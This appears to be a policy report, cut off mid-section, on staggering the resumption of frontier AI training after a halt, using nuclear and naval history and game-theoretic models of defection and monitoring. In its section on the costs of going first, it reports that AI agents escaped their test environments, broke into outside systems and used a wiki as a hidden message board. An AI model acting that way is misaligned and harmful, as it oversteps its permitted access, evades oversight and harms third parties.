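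Intelligence analysts also misjudged how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb. In 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date, and it repeated the estimate on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test. The first state to resume training could similarly overestimate how long its rivals would need to catch up if it relied on chip controls to protect its lead.

The bomb contributed to Japan's surrender, though historians disagree about how much. The nuclear monopoly also let the US send most of its army home while promising to defend Western Europe. It may have discouraged a Soviet attack there, but nobody can show that Stalin would otherwise have ordered one.

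The US nuclear monopoly did not enable Washington to impose its terms. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June. The US sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but it kept Berlin supplied with an airlift, and the blockade lasted almost a year.

The monopoly also failed to produce an agreement to keep other countries from building the bomb. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have taken charge of dangerous nuclear work, and the US would have given up its bombs once controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* attributes the failure to Stalin's realisation that the West could easily outvote the Soviet side on the Security Council. The plan would have required one state to stay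 behind until the other judged the arrangements safe, and a staggered resumption would put the waiting state in a similar position.

The results were modest partly because the US had very few bombs. By the government's later count, it had two at the end of 1945, nine a year later, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40% but would not by itself bring surrender. The first state might have a similar problem if it built a very capable model but lacked the chips to run many copies of it.

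American leaders also never tried to use the monopoly for conquest, so the case can't show that they would have failed. In the comments on KatjaGrace's post, one reader thought the US could have dominated the world if it had bombed Soviet cities at once and kept building. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory and industry in 1941 and 1942. Bostrom thinks people are reluctant to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, but that an AI might not be.

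AI differs from the bomb in ways that could make a lead either more or less decisive. AI models increasingly help to design their successors, which bombs could not do. A government might also be readier to use a cyber advantage, because it could do so without killing millions of people. But today's leading rivals have nuclear weapons to respond with, which the Soviet Union lacked in 1945, and the American monopoly lasted about eight times as long as a six-month head start. Judging by this case, a short lead over a nuclear-armed rival would probably not be decisive unless AI progress during those months was extraordinarily fast.

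### What going first costs

The first state to resume training would meet new dangers before anyone else. Parrack reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and took over a German software wiki to use as a message board. Others got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents.

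According to Parrack, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed the company by weeks to months. A two-month delay would use up a third of a six-month lead. Parrack therefore thinks a steadier pace might not slow the US at all. Some of the harm also fell on countries that weren't racing, such as Australia, so a waiting state would have reason to care how carefully the first state proceeded.

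A fixed head start could encourage carelessness. Miles Brundage, who also contributed to Kreps et al., argues that fierce competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences grow as models improve. If a lab knew when its rivals could resume, it would see each week of testing reduce its lead.

Rivals would also learn from the first state's successes without paying for the research behind them. OpenAI unveiled o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024. The release showed that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could produce a reasoning model, and that more thinking time improved the model's answers. Knowing that this approach worked, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* notes that DeepSeek charged about 4% of OpenAI's price and published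 R1's weights along with details of its training.

The Soviet Union had the same advantage with the bomb. Hiroshima proved that the weapon worked, and within a week the US government published a general account of how it had organised the project. Spies supplied the rest, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied an American design.

Going second would not help if the leader reached a decisive lead before the follower resumed, because the follower would learn from the leader's mistakes too late. But if no such lead is within reach, the first state suffers the accidents and failed experiments and gains only a few months of advantage. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues more generally that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish country, and so questions whether AI is an arms race at all.

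### If the first arrival does not end the danger

Some people favour going first for safety reasons. They expect a careful leader to reach advanced AI and then protect everyone from less careful projects. The main version of Gan's model makes the same assumption, and its results depend heavily on it.

In the model, the risk of catastrophe, meaning a disastrous failure or a loss of control, accumulates month by month. The risk rises with a country's AI capability and speed of progress, and falls as the country does more safety research. If one country runs at full speed to the end point, the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure based on the AI Futures Project's judgement. The follower learns about safety at half the leader's ordinary rate.

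In the main version, all danger ends when the first country reaches the end point. Gan also runs a version in which each country remains dangerous until it gets there itself.

| Scenario | Chance of catastrophe if the first arrival ends all danger | Chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
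| Both countries pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

The countries behave identically in both columns. In the last row, the leader uses the pause to make its restart fairly safe and then finishes first. At that moment the follower stops being a danger in the left-hand column, but in the right-hand column it keeps going with much less safety knowledge, and most of the risk comes from this last stretch.

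Gan describes the assumption as substantive, not a result of the model. It would hold if, for example, the leader carried out a "defensive intervention" against the other programme. That would require the leader to stop or secure the work of a rival that might have nuclear weapons and might be only weeks behind, while keeping control of its own AI. Assuming the leader could do this comes close to assuming that its lead is decisive. Anyone who doubts that a few months' lead would be decisive should therefore give more weight to the right-hand column, unless the follower would accept the leader's help voluntarily.

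Voluntary help with safety could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. When the leader alone pauses and the danger continues after the first arrival, the chance of catastrophe falls from 94% to 62% if the follower learns about safety at the leader's ordinary rate. It falls to 47% if the follower keeps its slower programme but also adopts half of what the leader learns. In Gan's equations, safety knowledge doesn't speed up capability research, so the leader can share it without shortening its lead. In practice, safety and capability research overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

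## Whether states told to wait would defect

A waiting state has to believe that its turn to train will come and that its position will still be tolerable when it does. If it doubts either, it can refuse to sign, withdraw, train in secret, copy the first state's models or attack them. Most of the evidence on when a state would do these things comes from formal models, which can be checked against two arms-control cases, one on nuclear tests and one on battleships. Recent statements from Beijing and Washington also suggest how China would react to an American head start.

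### Five ways to avoid waiting

**Refusing to sign** has the most effect when a near-equal rival does it, because the main competitor of the state resuming first would then be free to train. China might well refuse a sequence that let the US resume first. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for a slowdown and asked Washington to keep powerful chips from China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported a hostile response from China's commerce ministry. Days later, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported that Chinese experts think both sides of the American debate want to contain China. That article appeared in the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, so it is better evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to hear than of how it would answer a real offer.

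**Lawful withdrawal** limits how long a treaty can make an unwilling state wait its turn. Suppose a treaty has the four-month notice period that Finke recommends and gives the first state a six-month head start. A waiting state that gives notice on the day the first state resumes can start training two months early. If the head start is two years, it can start 20 months early. Withdrawal suits a near-equal rival with enough chips to start at once. A weaker state would lose whatever the agreement offered it and still have little to train with.

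**Breakout**, or training in secret while the agreement forbids it, also favours a state with plenty of compute, some of which it can hide. Such a state gains most while the first state is still frozen. A much weaker state has too few chips to gain much from a few secret months.

Copying suits the weaker state better because it has more to learn. Studying the first state's papers and products might not break the agreement. Stealing model weights would clearly violate it, but a government can deny the theft.

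**Sabotage or attack** slows the first state without speeding up the waiting state. It makes the most sense for a state that can't keep up on its own and has nuclear weapons or strong cyber forces to deter retaliation. A near-equal rival can usually start training instead, which is less dangerous.

A state can combine these. It might sign, copy what it can, build data centres and give notice when it is ready.

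### Why a promise to share later may not hold

The first state could promise not to exploit its lead. Political scientists have a well-developed account of why a rival might not believe it.

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why states fight when a bargain would spare both of them the losses of war. He argued that the absence of a world government does not fully explain it. One of his explanations is that states have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it. The other is the commitment problem, in which both states would prefer a bargain to war, but one would later have no reason to keep it.

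Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, can lead to war in three situations: preventive wars, attacks by states that gain from striking first, and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. Powell's examples of the last kind include the Golan Heights in 1967, since whoever held them would be stronger in the next dispute. A place in the order of resumption is similar, because a state that concedes it weakens its bargaining position in later negotiations.

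An example with invented numbers shows why the shift has to be large and rapid. Two states share benefits worth 10 a year for ten years. If the waiting state breaks the agreement now, it can secure half of the total, minus 5 in losses from the conflict, which leaves 45. If it waits a year, it can insist on only 20% of the remaining 90, or 18. Even if the other state gave it all of the first year's benefits, it would end up with 28. The other state can promise more than 20% in later years, but nobody can make it keep that promise once it is stronger.

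If waiting reduced the waiting state's share to 40%, it could get up to 46, so a bargain would be possible. A bargain would also be possible if its share fell to 20% for only two years and then returned to half, because it could get up to 49. This case resembles the fading leads in Gan's model. The commitment problem is therefore much less serious if a head start fades, unless the first state can use its years ahead to make the advantage permanent.

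The parties to a staggered resumption can also negotiate a smaller shift in power, because their own agreement creates the shift. States facing a rising power often lack this option. Two governments can shorten a head start from twelve months to three far more easily than they can change each other's economic growth.

The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two reasons to AI and concludes that they create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state reaches superintelligence. The information problem may be especially bad for AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead and each expect to win.

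### RAND's model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models a race between two countries. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. They choose at the same time, with the same information and the same payoffs. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first.

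The first country to develop AGI receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls below 50%, to x. If either accelerates, both suffer harm c, which stands for misuse, loss of control or war.

Accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, so it gains

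(0.5 − x)(A − B)

If this is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off at the baseline pace. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, where mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

Abraham and colleagues leave the payoffs as symbols. The table uses A = 10, B = 2 and x = 30%, which gives a gain of 1.6 from accelerating.

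| What the country and its rival do | Country's payoff if c = 1 | Country's payoff if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| The country accelerates alone | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Both accelerate | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 3.4 | 2.4 |

If the cost c rises from 1 to 2, a country no longer gains by accelerating while its rival holds back. But if its rival accelerates, it still gains 1.6 by joining in, however high c is, because it bears c either way. A waiting state that regards the first state's restart as reckless is in that position, so in this model fear of catastrophe alone would never make it hold back.

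That result depends on the shared cost being the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues note that the strategies would change if a second accelerating country added to the danger. With the numbers above, waiting would be the better choice if the second country's acceleration added more than 1.6 to the cost.

The report also has a version with repeated rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries collect smaller returns from ordinary AI progress. Let C be a country's return in a round when both keep to the baseline, and F its return when it accelerates alone. If each country has to pick one pace and keep it until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

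((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

With c = 1 and a 10% chance of AGI in each round, restraint needs to bring only 0.07 more per round than accelerating alone, but with a 50% chance it needs to bring 0.6 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, and AGI would probably be close when a halt on frontier training ended.

Two countries could also agree that if either accelerates, both will accelerate permanently. This threat works when AGI is unlikely in any given round and both countries do better in the meantime under mutual restraint than under mutual acceleration. It is weak when AGI is close, because there are no more rounds after AGI arrives in which to punish a defector.

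A staggered resumption differs from this model because neither of RAND's two strategies is a halt, the states would move at different times, and their payoffs would probably be unequal. Abraham and colleagues say that sequential moves, unequal payoffs or an advantage for the second mover could alter their results. They also mention that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the best models. If so, China would lose less by waiting than a symmetric model implies.

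### When holding back serves a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest can favour a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, a state either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for everyone. A pausing state is slower but takes no such risk, and it can still win.

C now stands for the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, as a multiple of the value of winning safely. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes all). The rival's chance of winning when both states follow the same policy is q, and the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe is s, set at 85%. σ measures uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence, and racing gives a speed boost of b = (1 − s)/σ.

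A state pauses if its rival also pauses when

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−b))q/(1 − s) − 1

It pauses even if its rival races when

C ≥ sW(e^b − 1)q/(1 − s) − 1

These formulas give the following thresholds for a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty (W = 1 and σ = 0.1).

| State | Its chance of winning if both follow the same policy | Lowest C at which it pauses if its rival pauses | Lowest C at which it pauses even if its rival races |
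|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rival | 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Strong leader | 90% | Always pauses | 1.0 |
| Weak follower | 10% | 3.7 | 16.8 |

Suppose both states think losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good. Two equal rivals would then each pause if they trusted the other to do the same, which Roussel and colleagues call Trust. A strong leader would pause too, but a weak follower would race to overtake it (Subversion). If the states thought losing control would be just as bad as winning would be good, equal rivals would race (Preemption). If they thought it would be five times as bad, the strong leader and the weak follower would both pause (Safe Harmony).

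The high figures in the last column count against a staggered resumption, in which one state holds back while its rival trains. A weak follower is the hardest to persuade because its restraint barely improves safety. The leader will probably win anyway, and in the model only the winner's conduct determines the risk.

But the first state does not have to race. If the waiting state believed the first state was training as cautiously as a pausing state does in the model, the lower thresholds would apply, and the threshold for an equal rival would fall from 8.9 to 1.6. The waiting state's decision could therefore depend more on its view of the first state's safety practices than on its view of the danger from AI in general.

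The winner's advantage (W) matters just as much. If W is 0.2, an equal rival pauses while its opponent races once losing control is about as bad as winning is good. Greater uncertainty (σ) also favours restraint. With winner-takes-all stakes and σ at 0.2, the two thresholds for an equal rival fall to 0.8 and 2.2.

In their essay *The Selfish Moratorium*, Roussel and colleagues say they think governments' fear of losing control of AI is growing. They point to the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew over 30,000 signatures, to American opinion polls, and to the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks. Much of this evidence is a few years old, and it shows concern more than willingness to stop. Roussel and colleagues also write that the major powers still seem to expect more benefit than harm from racing. In September 2026, US House Speaker Mike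 Johnson said that a moratorium would cost America its edge over China.

States that had already joined a halt would presumably be more worried than governments are in 2026. But they would allow training again because safety research had made progress, and that progress would reduce the fear that had made them willing to hold back.

### How much control a waiting state would need to keep

The calculation below is this report's own. It uses Gan's illustrative payoffs to estimate when a waiting state would prefer an ordered resumption to an open race. Survival is worth 1 to each state, and full strategic control is worth another 4. Development costs 0.8. If r is the risk of catastrophe and k is a state's share of control, the state's payoff is

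(1 − r)(1 + 4k) − 0.8

In an open race between equals, the risk is 40% and each state expects half of the control, so the race is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 to each. Suppose an ordered resumption cuts the risk to 20%, and the waiting state still loses the full 0.8 when its turn comes. If it expects a share k of the control, it prefers to wait when 0.8 × (1 + 4k) − 0.8 is at least 1.0, which means k must be at least 31%.

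The table adds a weaker state that would get 20% of the control in an open race.

| Risk under ordered resumption | Share an equal rival must keep | Share the weaker state must keep |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 9% |
| 30% | 39% | 14% |
| 40% | 50% | 20% |

An order that doesn't reduce the risk gives the waiting state no reason to accept a smaller share. When the risk falls from 40% to 20%, an equal rival can give up 19 percentage points of control and a weaker state can give up 11. The weaker state can give up a larger proportion of its share, over half, because survival is a larger part of what it has at stake.

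If waiting left the equal rival with only a 20% share at 20% risk, its payoff would be 0.64, which is 0.36 less than if it raced. It would refuse to wait unless the first state made up the difference. Learning from the first state's mistakes might help a little. If those lessons cut the waiting state's development cost from 0.8 to 0.6, the share it needed for waiting to match racing would fall from 31% to 25%.

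These thresholds assume that refusing leads to an open race. If refusing kept the halt in place, the waiting state would ask for far more. Gan values a continued mutual pause at 2.5 for each state, because the risk is only 10% and pausing lowers the payoff by 0.2. To match that at 20% risk, the waiting state would need 78% of the control, which no first state would concede. If China could block an American restart, as the MIRI draft seems to allow, it would have little reason to agree to one unless it expected the halt to collapse or badly wanted new AI itself.

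The results also depend on how much governments value control. Gan says no evidence guides the choice of 1 for survival and 4 for control. If those values were reversed, an equal rival would accept any share once the order cut the risk to 30%. Governments that disagree about an ordered resumption may therefore agree on the danger and differ only in how much they want control afterwards.

Nobody yet knows what share of control a state would lose by waiting six months. The earlier calculations suggest the loss would be small for a state with far less compute than its rival, but it could be large for one with equal compute.

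A state that prefers signing to racing might still cheat. In Gan's game, a state that breaks out while the other side is paused, and meets no response, gets a payoff of 3.2. An equal rival would get less than that from an ordered resumption at 20% risk, even if it kept half of the control. The waiting state would therefore be most tempted to cheat before the first state restarts, and whether it resisted would depend on its chance of being caught in time.

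### Sabotage and preventive attack

A waiting state that can't win a race might try to slow the first state instead. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a Threat of Sabotage situation, in which countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to interfere with one another's projects. It resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025.

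The arrangement is stable only if states can see one another's projects and have a good chance of disrupting them. Both conditions probably hold while frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but that could change. The arrangement also requires an awkward level of security, with projects safe from terrorists and criminals but still open to a rival government's spies and hackers.

A first state has good reasons to close that gap, and the defences that protect its lead from theft would also make sabotage harder. A waiting state's threats might therefore lose force during the head start, and it might feel pressure to act early. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under Threat of Sabotage as high, the same as under a US government project to build superintelligence first.

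Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would go as far as preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a determined programme. Strikes on data centres might do more, but the US and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to picture either starting a war over activity that looks harmless.

On the other side, they argue that states have accepted a risk of nuclear war before, as the US did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They think a state would be most likely to do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A race would also raise the chance of war in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

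A staggered resumption would weaken the argument from disbelief, since governments that had stopped training for years would already take superintelligence seriously. An attack would still look unjustified if the first state were training openly within agreed limits. The threat of sabotage therefore seems more useful for punishing a first state that exceeds its limits than for stopping a lawful head start. Full-scale war over a lead of a few months looks unlikely, but covert sabotage is easier to imagine because a government can carry it out cheaply and deny it.

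### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

In 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests without signing a treaty or agreeing on inspections, and they later resumed at different times. The US and Britain stopped at the end of October, as talks on a permanent ban began in Geneva. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November and then stopped. In December 1959, President Eisenhower declared that the US was free to resume but would give notice first.

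The Soviet Union was the first to resume nuclear testing. In July 1961, while the Geneva talks were still going on, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told weapons scientists that tests would restart that autumn. Moscow announced the decision on 30 August and exploded a bomb on 1 September. By President Kennedy's count, more than 40 tests followed in two months. One of them, on 30 October, yielded about 50 megatons and remains the largest human-made explosion.

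The US held an underground test on 15 September, two weeks after the Soviet restart. Its main atmospheric test series began on 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the restart. In a speech that March, Kennedy explained that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never take place. The Soviet government could prepare in secret and choose when to test.

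The Soviet Union's return to nuclear testing in 1961 is a real example of breakout after preparation. It fits the models in one respect, since the Soviet Union was behind in nuclear weapons and a lasting freeze would have preserved an American advantage. The models leave out other likely motives, including the Berlin crisis, in which the wall had gone up two weeks before Moscow's announcement. France, which had not joined the moratorium, had also begun testing in 1960.

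The head start didn't give the Soviet Union a decisive lead. Kennedy said the tests had produced substantial gains in weapon design but had not given it nuclear superiority. In August 1963, the three governments signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. With recursive acceleration, a state that waited eight months could fall much further behind.

A state told to wait under an AI agreement could prepare more openly than the Soviet Union did, since much of the groundwork for training might be legal. Inspectors who looked only for forbidden training runs would miss most of this work.

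### Japan and the naval ratios, 1922–1936

Japan accepted an inferior position by treaty and kept to it for well over a decade. The Washington Naval Treaty, signed on 6 February 1922, capped the tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) that each navy could maintain through replacements. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3.

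Japanese naval planners had wanted 70% of the American figure, which they thought was the minimum for defeating an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60%. The navy was taking close to a third of the national budget, and the US could outbuild Japan without a treaty. The treaty also froze fortifications on many Pacific islands, including the American bases in the Philippines and Guam, which made it harder for the US to fight near Japan.

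Katō's reasoning matches the acceptance calculation. He expected an open race to leave Japan with less than 60%. The freeze on bases made Japan's smaller fleet more useful in its own waters.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to smaller ships. Japan won parity in submarines and about 70% in light cruisers and destroyers, but only 60% in heavy cruisers. Many Japanese officers were furious. That November, a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi, who died the following year. By 1934, opponents of the ratios dominated the navy, and Japan was demanding equality.

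Japan then left mostly by lawful means. Article XXIII kept the Washington treaty in force until the end of 1936 and required at least two years' notice to end it then. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, and the treaty expired on 31 December 1936. While the treaty was in force, Japan cheated by building some cruisers over the 10,000-ton limit. But it waited until November 1937 to lay down the Yamato, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, when the treaty's limit had been 35,000.

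Japan accepted its lower rank for almost 13 years before it gave notice. A waiting state in an AI agreement would probably be less patient, because a head start is meant to let the first state move further ahead, while the naval ratios held the gap between the fleets roughly steady. Battleships also took years to build, so two years' notice gave the other navies time to respond, but a frontier data centre can be built in months.

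Japan was still industrially weak when it left the naval treaties, but different officers controlled its navy, and they had different expectations of what a race would bring. A waiting state's government could change its mind in the same way, though a six-month head start leaves much less time for that than the treaties did.

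## Whether a breakout could be detected and answered in time

A state considering cheating on a halt must judge whether its rivals would notice in time to respond. Gan's formal model quantifies this for a halt that applies equally to two states. No state has ever inspected another's data centres under an AI treaty, so the evidence on how inspectors might detect cheating comes from technical proposals and a few pilot projects. Earlier arms-control and environmental treaties are the main guide to rules on withdrawal.

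### The response window

The response window is the time a state has to respond to a rival's breakout before losing its position. For a leader that has stopped training, Gan calculates this window as the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart. If the follower would catch up in 12 months and the leader needs two months to restart, the leader has to discover the breakout within ten months.

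Restarting a paused program can take longer than discovering that a rival has restarted its own. After Moscow announced its return to nuclear testing in 1961, almost eight months passed before the main American atmospheric series began. An AI lab that had kept its chips running and its staff in related work could probably move faster, but its government would still have to decide whether an ambiguous finding justified ending the treaty. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which treated three tasks separately: collecting information, judging how much the cheating matters, and having a countermeasure ready in time.

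### How much monitoring deters a breakout

In Gan's agreement game, the leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, which is the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make if a secret programme existed. If the follower refuses, both states race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and then each chooses whether to pause or to train in secret. If inspectors find a secret programme within the window of w months, the other state restarts and the two race.

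Let C be a state's payoff from a mutual pause, B its payoff from a successful breakout and R its payoff from a race. The chance that inspectors find a breakout in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Monitoring deters a state if pausing is worth at least as much as the gamble:

C ≥ (1 − e^(−mw))R + e^(−mw)B

Monitoring also has to be cheap enough that both states still prefer the agreement to a race. If each unit of m costs a state η, it will pay for at most (C − R)/η. Together, the two conditions are:

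ln[(B − R)/(C − R)]/w ≤ m ≤ (C − R)/η

Gan's example sets C at 2.5, B at 3.2, R at 1.0 and η at 27, so the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month window, deterrence requires 0.383/12, or 0.032 findings a month. The agreement is possible because the states will support up to 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month.

At 0.032 findings a month, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme and would have only a 32% chance of finding it in time. That chance is enough to deter cheating because a state that cheats successfully gains 0.7, while one that fails loses 1.5.

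An attempted breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. This level of monitoring deters only a government whose payoffs are close to Gan's and which acts on them. A government that cared more about control, or thought the treaty was about to collapse anyway, might still try.

Reducing a breakout's chance of success to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month, six times as many. At Gan's price, this would cost each state 5.2, over three times what it gains from the agreement. With the most monitoring that both states would pay for, a breakout at the start of the pause would still have a 51% chance of success. The 10% standard would be affordable only if monitoring cost less than a third of what Gan assumes.

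### Why the time runs out

Because both states keep adding chips during the pause, a secret programme that starts later reaches the leader's frozen models sooner. With compute doubling every six months, Gan gets these results:

| Months into the pause | Response window | Findings a month needed to deter | Will both states pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | Yes |
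| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.044 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

The states will pay for at most 0.056 findings a month, so the agreement needs a window of at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months. The window shrinks to that length at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but neither state would pay them enough to do it.

A treaty with a fixed time limit for detection could become too lax as the pause goes on. A rule that inspectors must find any secret programme within a year would be strict enough for a programme that began on the first day of the pause. But a programme that began at month 12 would overtake the leader after 8.6 months, so inspectors who found it in its tenth month would meet the time limit and still be too late. Gan suggests tightening the limit over time or scheduling an earlier restart.

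How long the agreement lasts depends heavily on how quickly the leader can restart training. It lasts until month 14.8 if restarting takes one month instead of none, and until month 10.9 if it takes two. The price of monitoring matters at least as much. The agreement never begins if monitoring costs twice as much, but at half the price it holds through month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause, after which the scheduled restart would come before a breakout could succeed.

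### Rivals that are closer together

The agreement ends sooner, or never begins, with the stronger followers that Gan also tests. All of them start six months behind.

| Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Window at the start | Last month the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (main example) | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 27% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 42% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 71% | 6.0 months | Never begins |
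| 100% | 4.4 months | Never begins |

Parrack's compute ratios imply that China's pace would be a third to a half of the American pace. The agreement would then last about half a year at most and might not begin at all, which is a more realistic result for the US and China than 18.9 months.

If monitoring cost half of Gan's price, the agreement would need a window of only 3.4 months, so even a follower with as much compute as the leader could join. By Gan's formula, it would hold for about five months.

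When two states have equally good models, whichever trains in secret is ahead at once, and the question becomes how large a lead is decisive. Suppose it is the progress a state makes in its first Δ months at full speed. In month d of the pause, the window is then

(1/γ) ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1)e^(−γd)]

where γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity. If six months of progress is decisive, no agreement is possible. If it takes nine months, the agreement holds until month 5.7, and if it takes 12, until month 12.4.

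Slower growth in compute would delay these dates, and the window wouldn't shrink if nobody added chips. For equal states that start with a 12-month window, the formula gives 16.6 months if compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the year to mid-2026. Plan A would hold growth to roughly 1.6-fold a year in the late 2030s, which gives 31.5 months. Plan A's pause is meant to last five years, so it would need cheaper monitoring or larger gains from cooperation than Gan assumes.

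A large American advantage in compute gives the US more time to respond, because China would take longer to catch up. But it also means China would expect less from a race, and so would gain less from a pause that preserves the two sides' positions. In the main example, the follower is more tempted to cheat if the leader expects more than half of the control after a race. The agreement ends at month 10.8 if the leader expects 55%, and at month 2.9 if it expects 60%.

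### Where the model is weak

Gan invented the payoffs and the price of monitoring, so the dates show which inputs matter but are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. Passing both tests doesn't guarantee an agreement either, because both states will race if each expects the other to cheat.

The threat to restart may also not be credible. In the main example, a state that discovers a breakout restarts because its payoff is 1.0 if it does and 0.6 if it keeps waiting. Those payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race. In the simulation behind the model, a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of catastrophe, and at that risk the state would rather let its rival go ahead alone. The rival knows this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers the risk of a race, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The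 agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

Lower danger doesn't solve the problem. When Gan lowers the assumed chance that a race ends in catastrophe to 28%, the threat to resume racing is credible from the first day, but a pause is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts 5.3 months. Such an agreement seems to need danger high enough to make governments stop, but low enough that they would still race if a rival cheated.

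The model also assumes that a state loses its position once a rival passes its frozen models. But Gan's weak follower passes the frozen models during a 36-month halt and still finishes second, so being overtaken matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in cyber operations. If only the final ranking matters, this follower's breakout is not worth deterring, though a stronger follower's might be.

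Every finding in the game is true and public. Real inspectors would raise false alarms, and a false alarm that set off a restart would destroy a treaty that both sides were keeping.

### When one state is already training

A staggered resumption changes the calculation because a waiting state that breaks out has to catch up with models that are still improving. Suppose two equal states follow Gan's 18-month path and one has a six-month head start. If the waiting state secretly starts three months early with all of its chips, it finishes 1.1 months behind instead of 2.4. A hidden programme would have fewer chips, so it would gain less.

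The punishment for cheating is also weaker once one state has resumed training. During a mutual pause, each state can threaten to restart if the other cheats, but the first state has already restarted. It can still threaten to drop any limits it is observing, or to withhold any access or payments it has promised the waiting state. If it is training at full speed and has promised nothing, it can threaten only sanctions and sabotage. A waiting state would therefore be easier to deter if the first state began slowly.

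Cheating by the state that resumes first becomes the more serious problem, because inspectors there have to measure whether a training run is larger than the rules allow. That leaves more room for dispute than checking that no frontier training is happening in the state still waiting.

The waiting state would also have less time to react. Suppose a lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive, and the agreement lets the first state make six months of progress before the waiting state may resume. If the first state then broke its limits, it would need at most six more months to gain a decisive lead, which is less than the 6.9 months required for an agreement under Gan's payoffs. An agreement that was sound during the halt could therefore become unsound partway through the head start. The waiting state's natural response would be to start training immediately, so it would be safer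 if it could keep its chips installed and its teams ready.

### What inspectors could check

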